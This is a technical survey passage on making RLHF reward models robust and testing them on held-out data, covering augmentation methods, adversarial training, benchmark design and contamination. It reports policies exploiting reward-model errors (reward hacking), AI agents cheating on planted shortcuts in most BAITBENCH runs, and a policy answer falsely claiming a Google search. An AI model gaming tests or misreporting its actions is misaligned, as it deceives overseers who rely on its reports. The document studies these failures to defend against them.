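Off-topic answers are easy to reject. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) creates harder comparisons by editing an answer. Its method, Crome, asks a language model to list the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. For example, if it corrupts a date in a good history answer, the reward model should prefer the original. These pairs are counterfactual because they show what the answer would have looked like with one quality altered. Crome also pairs answers with unrelated prompts and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.

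The researchers trained scalar-head reward models from Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback and compared the methods on RewardBench (accuracies in per cent):

| Training data | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| With RRM's added pairs | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| With Crome's added pairs | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

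Crome's lead came mainly from safety, and RRM did better on difficult chat. RRM also improved reasoning scores in this comparison, although the RRM paper reported a drop. Its effect on a category therefore depends on the original data and the design of the reward model.

The better test of transfer used 23 of the rewordings and format changes from reWordBench, which the researchers reconstructed because it was not yet public. Crome had not been trained on any of these changes. The version of Crome that compares two answers directly was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower, in relative terms, than on the original RewardBench pairs, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of the sensitivity to wording remained.

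The main drawback is that the rewriting relies on a strong language model, here Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard of quality then influences the labels. A weaker model may be enough. When Gemma 3 27B did the rewriting, average accuracy on the altered pairs was 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% without added data.

Changing the training data to target specific faults has narrower effects. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied reward models' preference for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the fault, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the reward models on the results. The share of test pairs on which the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1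 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training against these features overcorrected. A developer who uses this method needs to know how much people like a feature before training the reward model against it. The tests covered the same five features that the training targeted. RewardBench scores hardly changed, so there was no sign of harm or wider benefit.

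### Separating features inside the reward model

Another approach restricts the input to the scalar head and leaves the preference pairs unchanged. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) splits the backbone's vector h into two shorter vectors. The first, z_c, has 128 numbers and is meant to contain whatever bears on preference, while the 512 numbers of z_n are meant to contain everything else, such as length or a flattering tone. The scalar head receives only z_c.

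Four additions to the Bradley-Terry loss encourage this split. Two KL penalties limit how much information each vector carries. A reconstruction term requires the two vectors together to preserve what was in h. A second head learns to predict the preferred answer from z_n, and training reverses its gradient before it reaches the backbone, so the backbone learns to remove any sign of preference from z_n.

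The labels do not distinguish features that cause a preference from those that merely accompany it. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length helps the second head too, so the reversed gradient pushes length out of z_n. Keeping it out of z_c depends on the KL penalty, which penalizes redundant information. The name "causal" therefore describes an aim that the loss does not guarantee.

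The method nevertheless improved average accuracy in both subjects the researchers tested. They trained separate reward models for maths and dialogue, from language models with 7 billion parameters, and averaged three runs:

| Test data | Standard reward model | Factored reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, same source | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Maths, five other datasets | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue, same source | 70.6% | 72.3% |
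| Dialogue, four other datasets | 59.7% | 62.3% |

The averages include some losses. On competition problems from MATH, one of the two familiar maths sets, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.4%. The unfamiliar maths sets were also easier than the familiar ones, and the tests used new datasets within each subject, so no reward model had to move from maths to dialogue. Policies gained more than the reward models did. After reinforcement learning with the factored reward model, the policy solved 89.6% of unfamiliar maths problems, compared with 83.1% with the standard one.

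The same study gives direct evidence that correcting for length does little to improve performance on unfamiliar data. ODIN and another method that penalises a named feature, both set to ignore length, scored 83.2% and 83.6% on the unfamiliar maths sets, barely above the standard model's 83.0%. The factored model was the least sensitive to length, even though it was not set to ignore length.

The factored reward model was also less affected by a planted phrase. The researchers put RRM's test phrase before 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, then before 30% of both in testing. Compared with models trained and tested on clean dialogue, the standard reward model lost 11.4 points on familiar data and the factored one lost 1.7.

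The design needs no new labels, and training for maths took 6.5 hours on eight GPUs. But it was less accurate than the standard reward model on unfamiliar maths when either the second head was removed (81.5%) or the two KL penalties were (74.6%).

### Adding answers that the reward model overrates

Adversarial training is a way to find and correct a reward model's worst mistakes before a policy learns to exploit them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. They pair each of these answers with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, labeling the ordinary answer as chosen and the adversarial one as rejected. They add these pairs to the training data, retrain the reward model from scratch, and search again for new mistakes.

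Even highly ranked reward models had such faults. A 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork could give high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text, and a 340-billion-parameter model, also from NVIDIA, rewarded answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs, respectively. The faults mostly did not carry over from one reward model to another, so each model has to be searched for faults separately.

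The method uses disagreement between reward models, but only when it is extreme. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold reward for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for the adversarial ones. The method therefore needs no human labels, but its search misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate.

About 1,000 added pairs and two rounds worked best. Larger numbers made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too alike. In tests with human preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. RRM also did well, though its training was less stable. The two methods could be combined. In a test with a gold reward model, the policy's best result improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a delay in overoptimisation.

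The retrained reward model shows little sign of broader improvement. It scored 84.0% on RewardBench, up from 83.3%. The policy tests used the same kind of prompts as the search, so they show resistance to the shift in responses that the method targets, but not to a change of subject. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary reward-model and policy training.

### Relabelling the policy's current answers

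The most direct response to a policy's drift is to have people label its new answers. According to *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues did this with answers from their best current policy, then trained a new reward model on the labelled answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes how developers can repeat the whole process, from collecting preferences to training the policy.

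This puts the labels where the reward model's errors matter. In the earlier example, the starting model gave an overrated bad answer once in 1,000 attempts, so a sample of 100 answers would have less than a 10% chance of including one. After training with a KL weight of 0.1, about 96 in every 100 answers are bad, so the labellers would almost certainly notice the problem.

Waiting that long is inefficient, however, because a preference pair corrects the error only if it contains one good answer and one bad one. If both answers come from the same policy, the chance of such a pair is 0.2% at the start and about 8% after the heavy training. With a KL weight of 0.2, when 13% of answers are bad, the chance is about 23%. Frequent relabelling after light training would therefore use labels more efficiently than one large round after the policy has collapsed. Pairing new answers with old ones would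 also help.

Each round requires new human labels. Some developers avoid the expense by having an existing reward model label the new pairs, but its mistakes then pass into the new data. Relabelling also covers only the policy's answers to the prompts in use, so it doesn't prepare the reward model for new subjects unless the developers add prompts about them.

Two methods try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, without new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model after each round of policy training, using unlabelled answers from the updated policy. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects for the change in the policy's answers without new samples either. Both methods can make better use of the old labels,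 but neither adds human judgements of kinds of answers that no labeller has seen.

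## How should a reward model be tested on held-out data?

The simplest way to test a reward model is to set aside a random sample of the preference pairs before training. This detects memorised labels, but it is a poor test for failure on unfamiliar data. The same prompts, raters and answer-writing models appear in both the training and test sets, so a reward model can rely on their peculiarities and still score well.

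### What a random split leaves in common

The overlap between training and test data is clearest when the pairs come from rankings. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, with each answer in eight of them. If a developer sets aside a random tenth of the pairs, nearly every answer in the test set also appears in several training pairs. Suppose answer A beat B in one training pair and B beat C in another. A reward model that has memorised those two results will probably rank A above C, and this will count as a success on the test even if the model has learned nothing about quality. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

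Splitting by prompt still leaves the same raters in both the training and held-out sets, which is why Verhoeven and colleagues kept each user's pairs in the same set. The rater can also be a language model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answers were correct for some of the difficult chat prompts in the first RewardBench. That favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, even if they have never seen the prompts.

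### Choosing what to hold out

A better test holds out whole groups of pairs. The choice of group determines which failures the test can reveal:

| Group held out | What a drop in accuracy may reveal |
|---|---|
| Prompt source, such as one website or dataset | Reliance on one kind of request or one way of phrasing it |
| Raters | Overfitting to particular people's tastes, or to how a group was recruited |
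| Answer-writing models | Reliance on the styles of familiar language models |
| Domain, such as law or chemistry | Missing knowledge, or standards that do not suit the new subject |
| Date | Failure on newer requests and better answers, or earlier scores inflated by leaked test items |

Testing on one held-out group gives limited evidence about how a reward model will perform on other groups of the same kind. If all the test answers come from a single new language model, the score may only reflect that this model's answers are unusually easy or hard to judge. With answers from 21 language models, as in the PRISM dataset, a developer can hold out a few models at a time and see how much the results vary.

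Splitting the held-out data both by prompt and by the model that wrote the answers helps to show why accuracy drops. Suppose a reward model's accuracy is 75% on familiar prompts with answers from familiar models, 73% when only the prompts are new, 67% when only the answer-writing models are new, and 65% when both are. Most of the drop then comes from the change in answers (response shift), so labelling new models' answers is likely to help more than collecting new prompts.

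A date split has to account for the language model's pretraining data as well as the preference data. If a benchmark was public before pretraining ended, the model may have been trained on it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reduced this risk by choosing benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model.

### How many pairs a test needs

If a reward model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error of p is

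√(p(1 − p)/n)

An accuracy of 70% on 500 pairs has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 4 points. The difference in accuracy between two independent sets of that size has a standard error √2 times as large, so its interval extends about 5.7 points either way.

A test with these two sets will often miss a true drop of 5.7 points, because the measured drop will be smaller than that about half the time. For the test to detect a drop 80% of the time, the true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Starting from an accuracy of 70%, the figures are:

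| Pairs in each set | 95% interval for one set | 95% interval for the difference | Drop detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | ±12.7 points | 19 points |
| 500 | ±4.0 | ±5.7 | 8.4 |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 | ±2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±1.3 | 1.8 |

A developer who tests two reward models on the same pairs can detect smaller differences, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. If the first model alone is right on b pairs and the second alone on c pairs, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

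√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If b is 45 and c is 25 out of 500 pairs, the first model leads by 4 points, with an interval of ±3.3, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The same formula applies to one reward model tested on the same pairs before and after rewording.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt tend to succeed or fail together. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. For 500 pairs from 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 2.2, which widens the ±4 points to ±6. Pairs from the same rater can have the same effect. A developer can account for this by recalculating the accuracy many times on random samples of whole prompts or whole raters.

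Wrong labels can also create an apparent drop. If a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability a, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random, the measured accuracy is

e + a(1 − 2e)

A reward model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82% when 10% of the test labels are wrong and 70% when 25% are. Moving to a dataset with less careful raters could therefore look like a 12-point failure to generalise. A second group of raters should label a sample from each dataset to show how often raters agree.

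### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) is a public held-out set designed to overlap less with other data. Its predecessor, *RewardBench* (2024), contained pairs of answers to prompts taken mostly from existing evaluations. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Twenty language models wrote most of the answers.

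In five of the six domains (factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic), the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

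Some choices in test design keep reward models from relying on shortcuts. To test whether answers followed precise instructions, the same language model wrote all four answers to a prompt, so a reward model could not use general quality to tell which one obeyed. For factuality, naturally occurring errors were harder to detect than errors a model had been asked to make, so a test made entirely of requested errors would overestimate how well a reward model detects natural ones.

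#### Why scores fell

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the second benchmark than on the first. One 70-billion-parameter model dropped from 95.1 to 76.5. Part of the drop comes from the format, since choosing among four answers is harder than choosing between two. If a reward model had a 95% chance of ranking the good answer above each bad one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the good answer 86% of the time.

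*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect, because it scored the newer benchmark in both formats. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | First RewardBench | RewardBench 2, one of four | RewardBench 2, as pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 97.6 | 87.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted judge | 86.8 | 73.2 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted judge | 77.8 | 67.5 | 75.8 |

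The drops of 10 to 14 points shrink to between 2 and 4 points when both benchmarks use pairs, so most of the fall for these models comes from the format. Only a small part could be due to harder or less familiar material. Older reward models fell further, and some may have depended more on the first benchmark's peculiarities.

#### Current scores and successors

The best scalar-head model in the comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026) was still the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1, which scored 84.1. A judge that consulted written criteria and ran checks scored 85.0, or 86.0 with extra material for each question. An experimental Skywork model from Liu and colleagues had already reached 86.5 in 2025. If we treat each domain as a random sample, a score of 84.1 has a 95% interval of about 2 points either way, so these small leads are weak evidence of a real difference without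 a comparison on the same questions.

The average of 84.1 also hides large differences between domains, such as 98.4 for staying on topic and 66.3 for precise instructions. On precise instructions, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9 for a judge with learned criteria and 64.1 for a Skywork reward model, although the Skywork model did far better on safety. The precise-instructions domain has only 160 prompts, so each score on it has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points.

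Several recent follow-ups cover particular uses. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests judgements of personal preference, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests the scoring of long research reports. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers answers that mix text and images.

### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set becomes less reliable each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose 20 reward models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a developer tests them on 500 pairs. If their chance errors are independent, the best will score about 73.8% on average, or about 75.1% with 100 models. Real reward models make many of the same mistakes on the same pairs, which reduces this inflation of the top score but does not remove it. The chosen model needs a second test on pairs that played no part in the choice.

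Public benchmarks become less reliable in the same way, through reuse by many developers. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a reward model that scored 93.8 on the first RewardBench. Further filtering and additions to its training data raised the score to 96.8, but the developers could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better reward signal. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first RewardBench and the new benchmark were less closely related for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to the new benchmark. They see this as a possible sign that other developers had optimised for the first one.

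Developers also tune on RewardBench 2. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 questions from each of five domains to improve a judge's instructions and tested the judge on the rest. This is better than tuning and testing on the same questions, but a random split within one benchmark can't show whether the improvement carries over to other data. It also leaves only 60 test questions on precise instructions.

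Training data can contain the test questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists several known overlaps, including one between UltraFeedback and a test of truthfulness called TruthfulQA. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of deliberate contamination by training one language model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. These were reasoning models, so the gap may differ for reward models.

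Searching for exact phrases finds only some of the overlap between training and test data. *Rufus-Air* searched its training data for every sequence of eight words in its maths and science tests and found 26 contaminated pairs of training and test items. It then compared texts by their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning), and a manual review of the closest matches found 42 more. Most of the 68 were copies or lightly reformatted versions of problems from one maths exam. *Rufus-Air* acknowledges that the two methods together can't rule out all leakage.

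AI agents that develop models can make a held-out test unreliable faster than people do, since they can run many experiments and may look for loopholes. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that six agents cheated in 21% to 76% of runs on average. An agent that is developing the reward model should have no access to the final test's labels or scores.

### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

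A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tasks. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The researchers also considered stronger policies, but so many of those policies' answers were correct that the choice mattered little. The correlation may therefore be weaker for a strong policy.

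Accuracy is a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used to train policies, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the policy's average score is 0.72, calculated from their published scores. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels. Without them the correlation is −0.72, so the benchmark was useful for identifying a terrible reward model but not for ranking the reasonable ones.

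Most of the negative correlation comes from five reward models that did not match the policy's training. Three are the Llama-based models described earlier. The other two were trained only on Skywork's preference data, while the policy was trained on prompts from Tulu's preference data. These two produced policies that averaged 57.0 and 58.5. The nine reward models that matched the policy's training all produced policies of about the same quality.

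Other studies have also found that a reward model's benchmark score can fail to predict the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the first RewardBench and the quality of the policies trained with them. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving while the other's average performance collapsed.

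#### Scores that are too close together

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives one reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. The paper measures this spread by reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's answers to a prompt.

A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still train one policy well and another poorly. Suppose it scores four answers −1, −0.01, 0 and 0.01. A policy that writes only the last three, equally often, has a reward variance of about 0.00007, so it gets almost no signal about which is best. A policy that writes the first answer half the time, and splits the other half evenly among the other three, has a variance of 0.25 and can quickly learn to avoid the first answer.

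The paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the gold reward and the score used in training.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model as the gold standard. Five reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept the gold standard's ranking but squeezed its scores together. After adjusting all the reward models to a common scale, they measured the following (the table leaves out two of the mixtures):

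| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with a perfect ranking raised the gold reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. It correlated most strongly with an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94. The exact values matter little because they come from a handful of models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect.

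A reward model with high variance can still be unsafe. In a second experiment with public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise as much. With longer training, the gold reward also levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the gold standard, and could fall. Variance affects how fast a policy learns, while accuracy affects whether it learns the right thing. For best-of-n, the paper proves that a perfect ranking is always optimal.

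*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to improve the accuracy measure by giving more weight to the ranking errors that do the most harm in policy training. The weighted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak. No fixed set of answers can fully replace testing the reward model with the policy it will train.

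### Checking one reward model with another

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models, one on each half of their preference data. They trained the policy against one, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the policy's answers. Both scores should rise if the policy is really improving, but only the train model's score should keep rising if the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to that model.

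They repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case the two scores agreed early in training, but later the test model gave the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually received low scores from the 52-billion-parameter test model.

The check can't detect errors that both reward models make. In the earlier example of best-of-16 sampling, the chosen answer scored 2.5 but had an expected gold reward of 1.25. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the test model will score that answer at about 1.9, revealing only half of the overestimate. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that shared pretraining makes such errors more likely, so the second reward model should start from a different pretrained network. Adding a judge that wasn't trained on the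 same preference data also helps, because it is less likely to share the two models' errors.

Bai and colleagues considered human comparisons a more rigorous test. People compare answers from versions of the policy saved at different points in training, which shows whether quality is still rising along with the reward model's score. This test costs more because it requires new labels.

They also compared the policy's scores with the range of scores in the preference data. Helpfulness scores stayed within the usual range, but harmlessness scores moved into its upper tail, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. Many policies from this stage of the project gave exaggerated responses to sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Plotting the two sets of scores takes very little effort and shows which answers people should read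 first.

### A test procedure

Together, these results suggest the following order of work:

1. Decide how large a loss of accuracy would matter, and calculate how many pairs are needed to detect it. For a drop of 4 points, that means about 2,000 independent pairs in each set.
2. Split the data before any training. Keep all pairs from one prompt together, and hold out whole prompt sources, raters, answer-writing models, domains and recent dates. Divide the held-out groups into a development set for making choices and a final set that nobody uses until the end.
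3. Search the training data for copies and close rewordings of the test prompts, using both exact phrases and embeddings.
4. Check the test itself. Have new raters label a sample from each group, and see how well a simple rule does, such as choosing the longer answer. If that rule scores far above chance, add pairs in which the shorter answer is better.
5. Choose the data, training settings and checkpoint on the development set alone. Then run the final test once and report accuracy separately for each group, with intervals that allow for shared prompts and raters.
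6. Sample answers from the policy that the reward model will train, on the prompts it will train on. Label some pairs of these answers to measure accuracy, and check that the scores are not too close together.
7. Run a short trial of policy training while a second reward model, from different preference data and preferably different pretraining, scores the answers. Save the policy at regular intervals, and investigate when the two scores separate.
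8. Have people read the answers with the highest scores from each saved policy, mixed with randomly chosen answers and with the scores hidden. They should check facts as well as style. One test question from Bai and colleagues had an answer that admitted ignorance and another that claimed to have searched Google and contained subtle errors, and their reward models strongly preferred the second. If reviewers find no serious fault in 300 randomly sampled high-scoring answers, the true rate among such answers is probably below 1%. If they find a repeated fault, label more examples of it and retrain the reward model before training the policy further.
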